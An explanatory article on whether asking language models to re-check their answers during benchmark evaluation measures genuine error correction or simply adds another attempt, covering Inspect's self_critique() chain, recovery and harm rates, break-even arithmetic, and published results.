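# Self-reflection prompts in language model evaluation: does re-checking an answer measure reasoning or add a second attempt?

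## What is a self-reflection step, and what is it supposed to measure?

A self-reflection step is a stage in testing a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) when the model reviews an answer it has just written and may change it. The tester asks the model a question, collects a draft answer, tells the model to look for mistakes in the draft or a trick in the question, and asks for an answer again. Usually only the revised answer counts towards the score. Researchers also call the procedure self-correction, self-critique or self-refinement, but they use these terms loosely. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "self-correction" for everything from a model working alone to a model with help from search engines and other tools. Experiments on whether revision improves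 answers have had mixed results.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. GSM8K, which appears very often in this literature, has a test set of 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The score is normally accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

A benchmark fixes the questions but not the rest of the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including instructions, worked examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The tester writes most of the prompt, and it can matter more than the choice of model. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) gave the GSM8K problems to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash under two prompts. The model solved 37.3% when told to answer without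 intermediate steps and 93.1% when asked to show its working first. Asking for the working is called chain-of-thought prompting, and the classic wording is "Let's think step by step". It helps because a model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so later steps can build on the steps already written.

The same model can also answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the text is. It runs from 0 to 2 in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.solver* reference, with higher values giving more random text. Runs can still disagree somewhat at temperature 0, according to the institute's *Model Grading* guide.

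A model will often answer the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right. If a tester asks twice, without mentioning the first attempt, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Half of those changes will be from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, so the average score stays at 70%. Someone who looked only at the changes from wrong to right could easily conclude that the model had corrected its mistakes.

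Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without a special request, and the chain often includes checks. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) instructs evaluators to find these checks by scanning the reasoning for phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double check". A reasoning model may therefore have reviewed its work several times before anyone asks it to. These checks belong to the first pass, meaning the model's first complete answer together with the reasoning that led to it. A second pass is any further call in which the model answers the same question again, and a self-reflection step is a second pass with an instruction to review the first answer.

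### Three ways to ask for a check

The method that uses the least compute is to put a warning in the original prompt, such as "this may be a trick question, so read carefully". This takes one call to the model, with no second pass, because no draft exists yet.

Liu and colleagues asked models to translate French sentences but refuse the offensive ones, and compared a warning of this kind, given before translation, with a review of the finished translation. With OpenAI's GPT model, the two methods caught offensive sentences equally well, but the review let through 97.8% of the harmless sentences, compared with 82.9% for the warning. This is probably because the model could use both the French and its own English translation during the review. Gemini did better with the warning, so a draft seems to be useful evidence for some models but not all.

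A tester can instead wait for the draft and then ask for a review in a second turn. This takes two calls, and the second reply contains both the model's judgment of the draft and its final answer. Kamoi and colleagues call this method direct refinement. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* for logic puzzles in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. In the review turn, they prompt the model to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier, check the clauses one at a time, and then either confirm the assignment or supply a corrected one.

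The longest arrangement is a chain of three calls: draft, critique, revision. Stav and colleagues switched to this for harder open-ended questions because they thought a separate critique can expose gaps in the reasoning before the model commits to a new answer. Their critique prompt tells the model not to assume that the draft is right or wrong, and not to write a new answer yet. The revision call then receives the question, the draft and the critique. The extra stage adds a risk, because the revision starts from the critique even if the critique is unsound. The number of calls also grows quickly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, count one call for a plain answer, three after one round of critique and revision, and five after two.

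These arrangements are easy to confuse when the review prompt contains instructions that the original prompt lacked, because the second answer then benefits from better instructions as well as from the review. Huang and colleagues argue that some published gains came from this, and that the fair comparison puts the extra instructions into the original prompt.

### Who knows that the answer was wrong?

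What a self-reflection step measures depends largely on the information the model receives between its two answers. Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where the same model revises its answer with no tools, no answer key and no indication of whether the draft was right. External feedback comes from outside the model, such as the error message from running a piece of code, and oracle feedback comes from the answer key.

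Oracle feedback can be hard to spot because the model doesn't have to see the correct answer. The experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its draft was wrong. A right answer could therefore never be replaced by a wrong one, and the score could only rise or stay the same.

Telling a model which of its answers are wrong can raise its score without any reflection. Suppose a model scores 60% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If it is told which answers are wrong and guesses blindly among the other three options for each, it will get about a third of them right, and its score will rise to about 73%. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when they used the answer key to decide which answers it should revise. When the model had to decide for itself whether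 to keep its answer, its score after one round of review was 75.1%.

The wording of a review prompt can leak the same information. Liu and colleagues collected prompts from earlier studies, including "Reflect on your incorrect solution", which a tester can truthfully send only after checking the answer key. Another prompt in their list, "What's the problem with the above answer?", presupposes a fault whether or not there is one. Huang and colleagues' default prompt is more neutral, opening with the assumption that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

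### The self_critique() chain in Inspect

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute made it open source in May 2024 and runs many of its own evaluations on it, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of questions and target answers, one or more solvers that produce the model's answer, and a scorer that compares that answer with the target. The introductory example in the institute's *Inspect* documentation is a small test of whether models can tell what a character in a story falsely believes. It runs three solvers in sequence, chain_of_thought(), generate() and self_critique(). The last is a self-reflection step, so a newcomer who copies the example includes one too.

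While a question is in progress, Inspect keeps two things that matter here: the message history and the current output. The generate() solver calls the model, adds the reply to the history and sets the output to that reply. The source code in the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* guide shows what self_critique() does next:

1. It inserts the original question and the draft into a critique template and sends this off as a fresh request. The critic does not get the rest of the conversation, such as an instruction to think step by step.
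2. It inserts the question, the draft and the critique into a second template and adds the result to the message history as if a user had written it.
3. It calls generate() again on the whole history, and the new reply replaces the old output.

The default critique template describes a good answer as one that is comprehensive and "NEVER refuses to answer". If the draft is already correct, it instructs the critic to reply only "The original answer is fully correct". The second template instructs the model to give "an improved answer", or to repeat the original exactly if it was correct, in the format "Answer:" followed by the answer.

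Several details in this prompt could change a score for reasons that have little to do with finding errors. The ban on refusing may be an instruction that the original prompt didn't contain. The answer format may also raise the score. The match() scorer in the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* guide checks by default whether the output ends with the target. If the target is "Paris", a draft reading "Paris is the capital of France" fails and "Answer: Paris" passes, although both give the correct answer.

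The Inspect chain also samples another answer even when the critique finds no errors, so the only safeguard for a correct draft is the instruction to repeat it. By contrast, in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), a study of exam-style medical questions, reflection stops as soon as the model reports no errors.

By default, the model under test critiques its own answer, but self_critique() accepts any other model as the critic, and the institute suggests experimenting with one. With a different critic, the result is no longer intrinsic self-correction. A strong critic can give a weak model the right answer almost directly, so Kamoi and colleagues do not count such cross-model set-ups as evidence that a model can improve its own answers.

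The scorer runs after the model has revised its answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* guide, the code for includes(), a scorer that looks for the target anywhere in the answer, reads only the text of the current output, which by then is the revision. Similarly, a scorer that uses a second model as a grader gives it only the original question and the final answer by default. The draft stays in the message history and can be read in the log, but it doesn't affect the reported accuracy. A tester who wants the draft scored must set that up, for example by calling Inspect's score() function before the critique begins.

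### One question from draft to score

Here is an invented question. A snail sits at the bottom of a well 3 metres deep. Each day it climbs 3 metres, and each night it slides back 2. On which day does it get out?

This snail puzzle closely resembles an old one with a much deeper well, in which the snail's net progress of 1 metre a day matters. A model that follows the old pattern may write in its draft that the snail gains 1 metre every 24 hours and so gets out on day 3. The correct answer is day 1, because the snail reaches the top before the first night. It is a trick question in the sense used here because a detail changed from the familiar puzzle makes the obvious answer wrong.

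Now the tester sends a second message, telling the model to review its answer and check for trick questions. The model writes a critique noting that its draft subtracted a night's slide that never happens, then changes its answer to day 1. The scorer compares this with the key and gives the model full marks for the question, so the final accuracy figure doesn't show that the draft answer was day 3.

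The model may have found its mistake, but the transcript would look much the same if something else had led to the correction. The model wrote more text before its final answer, and extra working sometimes helps whatever its subject. It also generated a second answer, and if three drafts in ten would have said day 1 anyway, some of the apparent corrections are luck. The tester also told it that there might be a trick, which is a cue about what kind of error to expect. On the ordinary version of the puzzle, with a 10-metre well and a correct draft of day 8, the same cue might lead the model to look for a trick that isn't there.

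### Where the practice came from

Two papers from March 2023 did most to establish the method. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, took their inspiration from the way people redraft what they write, and gave the example of an email that begins as "Send me the data ASAP" and becomes a polite request. If M is the model, x the task, p a prompt for each stage, and ‖ the joining of texts end to end, one round of their procedure is:

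- draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- feedback: fb₀ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y₀)
- revision: y₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀)

The same M appears in all three lines, and the cycle can repeat up to four times in the experiments. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the method as a way of using more computation on an answer so that the model can "think twice".

Most of the tasks in *Self-Refine* had no single right answer. GPT-4's share of preferred replies in a dialogue task rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to failure to notice errors, since in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The difference between the tasks seems important for later work. An instruction to improve an email does little harm because an email can nearly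 always be a little better, but a benchmark answer that is already right is best left unchanged.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses trial and error instead. The system attempts a task, receives a signal of success or failure, writes a note about what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its prompt. In household games and programming, the signal came from fixed rules, program tests or a model's own judgement. In HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the signal came from comparing the answer with the answer key, and the system retried only the questions it had failed. The reported improvement of 20% on HotPotQA is therefore a result with oracle feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues classify it that way.

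SmartGPT brought the idea of using reflection to correct a benchmark score to a wider public. The YouTube channel AI Explained presented it in May 2023 in the video *GPT 4 is Smarter than You Think*, and its maker argued that published results understated what GPT-4 could do. SmartGPT collected several step-by-step drafts, typically three, then had GPT-4 look for flaws in them as a "researcher" and give a final answer as a "resolver". On 25 formal logic questions from MMLU, plain GPT-4 scored 68%, step-by-step prompting averaged about 75%, and the full system reached 84%. The full system got only four more questions right than plain GPT-4 (21 against 17), which is weak evidence for the video's claim that about half of GPT-4's errors could be corrected. The resolver also had several drafts to choose from, so the test can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of more attempts.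 The video's argument has held up better than its results. If a model can do better when it checks its work, a test without a check understates what it can do.

### Two readings of the final score

Under that argument, the score after self-reflection measures what the model can do when it checks its answer. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous will probably want this score, since a determined user can also ask the model to check its answer.

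The other reading treats the score as a measure of first-pass reliability, meaning how often the model's first answer is right and how consistently it is right over repeated runs. A final score of 78% could come from a model that got 78% right on the first attempt and changed nothing, or from one that got 60% right at first and then corrected enough answers to reach 78%. The first model would be much more useful to anyone who acts on first answers.

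The two readings can rank models differently. On the 234 logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 184 at the first attempt and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177. After the review turn, Claude Haiku led 219 to 217. Margins this small may well be noise, but a table of final scores alone would have put Claude Haiku first without showing that DeepSeek led before the review.

The appropriate reading depends largely on how people will use the model. If a company has the model draft, critique and revise every answer before the customer sees it, using three calls per answer, it can fairly treat the revised score as the ordinary quality of its service. But someone who types a question into a chat window and acts on the first reply needs to know the accuracy of the draft, which self_critique() with a standard scorer doesn't calculate.

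## How can a second pass raise or lower a score?

A second pass can change a score only by changing individual answers. To see how it does so, a tester has to mark the draft as well as the revision. Each question then has one of four outcomes:

- a right answer stays right
- a right answer becomes wrong
- a wrong answer becomes right
- a wrong answer stays wrong

A second pass adds one mark for each wrong answer it corrects and removes one for each right answer it makes wrong. Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the score. A rise of ten marks could mean ten corrections and no new mistakes, or sixty corrections and fifty new mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, used these four outcomes to investigate why earlier studies of self-correction disagreed.

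A second pass can correct about as many answers as it makes wrong, which leaves the score almost unchanged. Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 critique and revise its answers to the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and its accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. The revisions turned 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so they changed whether the answer was correct on about a quarter of the questions.

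Readers usually can't tell from the two totals in a published result how many answers the second pass corrected and how many it spoiled. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works through an example from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. GPT-4 must have spoiled eight more answers than it corrected, but it could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen.

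### The formula and the break-even point

The raw counts depend on how many wrong answers the model had to work on, so it helps to turn them into rates. The recovery rate, R, is the share of wrong first answers that the second pass makes right. The harm rate, H, is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. If A is first-pass accuracy, then a share 1 − A of the questions start out wrong and the second pass corrects (1 − A)R of the whole test. It also spoils AH of the whole test. So:

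change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

This is bookkeeping and involves no theory of how models revise. It holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has measured all three quantities. The score stays the same when (1 − A)R = AH, which rearranges to:

break-even point: A = R / (R + H)

Revision raises the score of a model whose first-pass accuracy is below this point and lowers the score of a model above it.

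If a model fixes 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones on a second pass, its starting accuracy determines whether its score rises or falls. On 1,000 questions, a model that starts at 60% fixes 160 of its 400 wrong answers and spoils 30 of its 600 right ones, for a gain of 130 answers, or 13 points. A model that starts at 95% fixes 20 of its 50 wrong answers but spoils an average of 47.5 of its 950 right ones, for a loss of 2.75 points. Gains and losses balance at a starting accuracy of 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%.

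The model in this example is eight times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but a second pass still lowers its score when first-pass accuracy is 95%, because right answers then outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Reitich's condition for a gain is R > H × A/(1 − A), where R is the share of wrong answers fixed, H is the share of right answers spoiled, and A is first-pass accuracy. The multiplier A/(1 − A) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. If a model at 95% spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers (about 5.3%), its score falls even if it corrects every error.

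The same rates of fixing and spoiling answers can therefore raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's. Yang and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a second pass raised Llama3-8B's score from 71.0% to 78.1% and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama fixed more of its errors (44.9% against 23.9%) but also spoiled more of its right answers (8.3% against 3.2%). The starting scores explain the opposite results, because in the formula either model's pair of rates gives a gain at 71% and a loss at 93.6%. GPT-4 Turbo's rates would have added about 4.7 points to Llama's starting score, and Llama's rates would have taken about 4.9 points off GPT-4 Turbo's.

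A model can have a high recovery rate without finding its errors. The model from the earlier example, which answers again from scratch with a 70% chance of being right, has a recovery rate of 70% and a harm rate of 30%. Its break-even point is therefore 70%, the same as its initial accuracy.

The break-even point also has a meaning when revision goes on for several rounds. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. They derived a formula for accuracy after t rounds:

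accuracy after t rounds = U − αᵗ(U − A)

If the rates are constant, U equals R/(R + H), which is again the break-even point, and α equals 1 − R − H. In the example above, the model that starts at 60% rises to 73%, then 80%, then 84%, and gradually approaches 89%. The model that starts at 95% falls to 92%, then 91%, and approaches the same 89%. The weaker model never passes 89%, however many rounds it gets.

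### Revision in 29 open-weight models

The broadest set of before-and-after results comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which covers 29 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The three benchmarks are GSM8K, BoolQ and Corr2Cause. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a short passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of statements about correlations supports a claim about causes. Some models lack results on some benchmarks, leaving 82 model-benchmark pairings. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 pairings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

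Twelve of the 20 BoolQ losses were under one point, but Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is well below chance on a yes/no test, so the likely cause is many unreadable answers or some systematic reversal. Ordinary second thoughts seem an unlikely explanation.

Llama-3.1-8B made one of the largest gains. Its counts for the 1,319 GSM8K problems were:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
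|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

First-pass accuracy was 230/1,319, or 17.4%, and accuracy after revision was 567/1,319, or 43.0%. The recovery rate was 381/1,089, or 35.0%, and the harm rate was 44/230, or 19.1%. The formula gives 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, a gain of 25.5 points. So the model overturned nearly one in five of its right answers while its score more than doubled. It could afford to, because it had so few right answers to lose. Its break-even point is about 65%, and with the same two rates a model that started at 80% would have lost about 8 points. (A first-pass score of 17% is suspiciously low for school arithmetic, and part of the gain may be a matter of answer format.)

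On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B kept 2,762 right answers, spoiled 159, fixed 122 and left 227 wrong. Its recovery rate was also 35.0%, and its harm rate was 5.4%, less than a third of the smaller model's. Its score still fell by 1.1 points, because it started at 89.3%, above its break-even point of 86.5%. Zhang gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.1 points for the loss, which barely excludes zero. OLMo-3.1-32B gained 1.7 points on the same benchmark. It fixed only 20.7% of its errors, but it spoiled only 1.4% of its right answers.

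In Zhang's full results on GSM8K, nine of the ten models that started above 50% gained. Nine of the ten losses came from models that started below 40%, including Gemma-3-12B, which dropped from 17.8% to 5.8%. This is close to the opposite of what the formula would predict if weak and strong models had similar values of R and H. The formula still holds for every one of these models because it is arithmetic, but the assumption of similar values does not.

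The scores also need careful interpretation because the models did not all follow the same procedure. Some gave a new answer directly, some had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and some reasoning models wrote out a chain of reasoning before a separate prompt asked for the answer. OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after review, with no changes in either direction, but in 432 cases the software kept the draft by default, without an explicit decision from the model. Its stable score may therefore not reflect steady judgement. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off the reasoning in 650 of the 1,319 drafts and 546 of the revisions, so its result is weak evidence of what the model does when it can finish reasoning.

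The records are also incomplete. Zhang could recheck only two of the 82 pairings from question-by-question files. In one summary, Llama-3.1-70B goes from 35.5% to 36.1% on GSM8K, but in another it falls from about 35.5% to 8.3%, and nothing establishes how the two runs are related. The study includes no commercial frontier models. The general finding that revision often lowers scores and often raises them is probably still true despite these problems, but a comparison between two particular models in the table may not be reliable.

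### What moves the two rates

Stronger models might be worse at fixing their errors, because the errors they still make are the hard ones. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and, when asked to check its errors, fixed five of 30 (16.7%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku got 66% and 70% right and fixed 26.8% and 29.1% of their errors. Li suggests that the weaker models mostly make calculation slips, which they can catch on a second look, while the stronger one misreads the problem or sets it up wrongly. This is plausible, but with only 30 errors, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's recovery rate runs from 6% to 35%. Li also gave the models only their wrong answers to revise, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would change a right answer to a wrong one.

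If recovery does fall as models improve, a strong model can gain only if it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the results of Yang and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-72B fixed just 7.5% of its GSM8K errors but spoiled only 0.1% of its right answers, which puts its break-even point near 99%. It started at 95.7% and gained 0.2 points, which hardly justifies the cost of a second call.

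The effect of a second pass also depends on the task. Stav and colleagues found that none of the five models changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the logic-puzzle questions, compared with as much as 13.25% on their other question sets. They think this is because a model can check a solution to such a puzzle clause by clause. Gemini 3 Pro started at 97% on the puzzles, then corrected all its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones.

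The contrast is sharper in more recent models. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asked thirteen frontier models to choose the best of four designs for a system that serves language models to users. The models were given the output and code of a simulator with a planted flaw. On half the problems the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design, and on the other half the recommendation was still sound. After the model made its first choice, a second message asked it to review that choice and name any limitation of the simulator that it thought important.

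Each model faced 58 problems three times, for 174 attempts. GPT-6 Astra got 153 right at first. In the review, it fixed 14 of its 21 errors, all cases where it had rejected a sound recommendation, and made one new error. GPT-5.6 Terra got 89 right at first, then fixed 17 errors and made 15 new ones, for a net gain of two. Here the much stronger model gained far more, although it started at 88%. The review request gave the models a cue by mentioning the simulator's limitations, and the models could also open files they had skipped. Hwang and colleagues say they can't separate these influences from reconsideration itself.

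The table puts these cases side by side, with rates and break-even points worked out from the published counts and percentages.

| Model and test | First-pass accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 | Zhang |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.1% | −0.5 | Stav and colleagues |
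| GPT-5.6 Terra, design choices | 51.1% | 20.0% | 16.9% | 54.3% | +1.1 | Hwang and colleagues |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 | Zhang |
| GPT-6 Astra, design choices | 87.9% | 66.7% | 0.7% | 99.0% | +7.5 | Hwang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 | Zhang |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | +3.0 | Stav and colleagues |

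Both rates depend on the questions and on the content and wording of the review request, as well as on the model. Zhang found that wording mattered when testing five versions of the request on BoolQ. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the same request also included notes from another model, Llama 3.2 broke 100. Testers therefore can't assume that R and H measured in one set-up will hold in another.

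### Revising only some answers

A developer could keep the drafts that seem correct and send only the doubtful ones back for a second pass. This ought to preserve most of the corrections and avoid much of the harm from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, worked out when this can pay. Let W be the share of wrong drafts that the system sends back, and V the share of right drafts that it sends back. The change in accuracy becomes:

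(1 − A) × W × R − A × V × H

where R and H now apply to the drafts that go back. Always revising is the case in which W and V are both 1. Selective revision raises the score if W/V is greater than AH / ((1 − A)R).

For the example model at 95%, with R = 40% and H = 5%, that threshold is about 2.4, so the system must send back wrong drafts at more than 2.4 times the rate of right ones. Suppose it sends back 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it fixes 12 and spoils about 5, for a gain of 0.7 points instead of the 2.75-point loss from re-checking every draft. A perfect selector, which sent back every wrong draft and no right ones, would gain 2 points. That is the maximum at this recovery rate, because there are only 50 errors to fix.

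Zhang compared never revising, always revising and revising selectively. The selector was a small statistical model that used features of the first answer, such as the language model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. Its results varied a great deal:

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
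| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, revision alone lowered the score, but adding selection raised it above that of the first answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the gain came from revision, and the selector added 0.6 points. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the selector eliminated a gain of more than 27 points. A developer who compared selective revision only with the first answers would credit the selector with Llama's whole improvement, so Zhang insists on also comparing it with revision alone.

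Zhang also recorded which of the three policies a selection procedure chose for each pairing. On BoolQ, it chose selective revision for 24 of 28 models. On GSM8K, it chose selective revision for only 11 of 28, always revising for another 11, and never revising for six. In 10 of the 82 pairings, the chosen policy scored lower than the first pass. Zhang couldn't confirm in every case that the procedure had been set up without the questions used for the final comparison, so some of the gains may be overstated.

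Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on 29 combinations of model and task, excluding changes caused only by an answer becoming readable or unreadable. The smallest models had plenty of errors to fix, but their confidence did not reliably show which answers were wrong. The larger models' confidence was more useful, but they had hardly any errors that revision would fix. Selective revision looked even marginally worthwhile in only one of the 29 combinations, and the gain there was negligible on fresh questions.

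## Do models improve when asked to re-check their own answers?

Models sometimes improve when asked to re-check their answers. On logic puzzles where a model can test its answer against stated rules, a second pass has raised scores by as much as 30 points. On commonsense and expert-knowledge questions, it has often changed scores little, and in some experiments it has lowered them substantially. Almost all of the first careful experiments had negative results, while later results are mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks, prompts and scoring rules that researchers chose.

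### The 2023 result

Huang and colleagues took methods whose inventors had reported large gains and ran them without the answer key. Each model drafted, critiqued and revised its answers for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 did the full GSM8K test and all 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. To save money, they gave GPT-4 samples of 200 questions, and both models did the same 100 questions from HotpotQA. All figures are percentages:

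| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Revised with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

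No score rose when the model worked alone. Every score rose when the answer key protected the right drafts from revision.

The most striking result in the table is GPT-3.5's 37.7-point drop on CommonSenseQA. A drop that large means the model changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

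The wording of the prompts probably contributed. These two tests mostly reused the prompts from an earlier method, RCI. Its critique prompt, which Tie, Yuan and colleagues reproduce in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), tells the model to "find problems with your answer", and the next prompt tells it to improve the answer based on those problems. A model that follows these instructions literally will find a problem in every answer.

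Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, which reduced some of the losses but produced no gains. GPT-4-Turbo first scored 91.5% on GSM8K. After one round of review, it scored 88.0%, 90.0% or 91.0%, depending on the prompt, and the smallest of these drops is one question out of 200. The prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation" lowered Llama-2's arithmetic score the least, from 62.0% to 58.0%, but gave its worst result on CommonSenseQA, where its score fell from 64.0% to 24.0%.

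Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the consistent direction across four models is better evidence than any single row.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" suggests that a well-trained model's first answer is already the best it can do with a given prompt, so asking for a review adds no information about the question and can only pull the model away from that answer. This explanation is less convincing than the paper's data, because if it were generally true, re-checking without outside feedback would never help. A model writes its first answer one token at a time and can't test a complete solution until it has written one, so re-checking can sometimes catch errors that it couldn't have caught while writing.

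### Help on one test and harm on another

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, worried that repeatedly asking a model to revise hints that its last answer was wrong. They had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, critique each one separately, and then write a final answer given all four answers and critiques. In a comparison run, they gave the model the four answers without critiques, which helps separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of having several drafts.

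Critiques helped on TruthfulQA, whose questions often lead to answers that repeat common falsehoods. The average score was 66.8 for a single answer, 60.7 for a final answer based on four drafts, and 72.8 when the model also had its critiques. On HotpotQA, the corresponding accuracies were 80.3%, 80.8% and 76.2%, so adding critiques to the drafts lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

The two results aren't quite comparable. The TruthfulQA score came from BLEURT, a program that rates how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so some of the gain may come from phrasing. The HotpotQA accuracies came from people who read 1,000 answers. An automatic check for exact matches showed a HotpotQA loss of 13.5 points, more than three times the loss the human readers found, but most of that larger loss was probably due to changes in wording.

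Li and colleagues then sorted the HotpotQA questions by how often the model's drafts were right, using ten drafts per question, including some wrong ones they got by altering the question. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the drafts were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Some of this pattern is automatic, because when all the drafts are wrong, reflection can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. But that doesn't explain the difference between easy and hard questions, which suggests that a critique adds more when the question needs more thought.

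One paper advises developers to use reflection when a model's repeated answers disagree. This is a sensible rough guide, but agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 gave poor estimates of how many drafts were right.

### Different methods on the same questions

CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues' set of tests, is useful because it compares methods on the same material. They drew about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and tested models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some methods use search engines or other tools, but four rely on the model alone. Two of these, RCI and Self-Refine, are cycles of critique and revision. In the third, chain-of-verification (CoVe), the model writes questions about the facts in its draft, answers each one separately, and uses the answers to correct the draft. The fourth is Reflexion without its usual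 external feedback.

The table gives the average change in points. MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of very difficult science questions.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass accuracy | 80.0% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| RCI | −3.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| CoVe | −1.4 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.9 |
| Self-Refine | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 |
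| Reflexion without tools | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 |

On GSM8K alone, the average effect ranges from a loss of 18.8 points with Reflexion to a gain of 5.8 with CoVe, so testing only one of these methods would determine whether self-correction looked harmful or helpful. RCI, the method behind much of the 2023 result, had little effect on arithmetic here and again lowered the score on commonsense questions.

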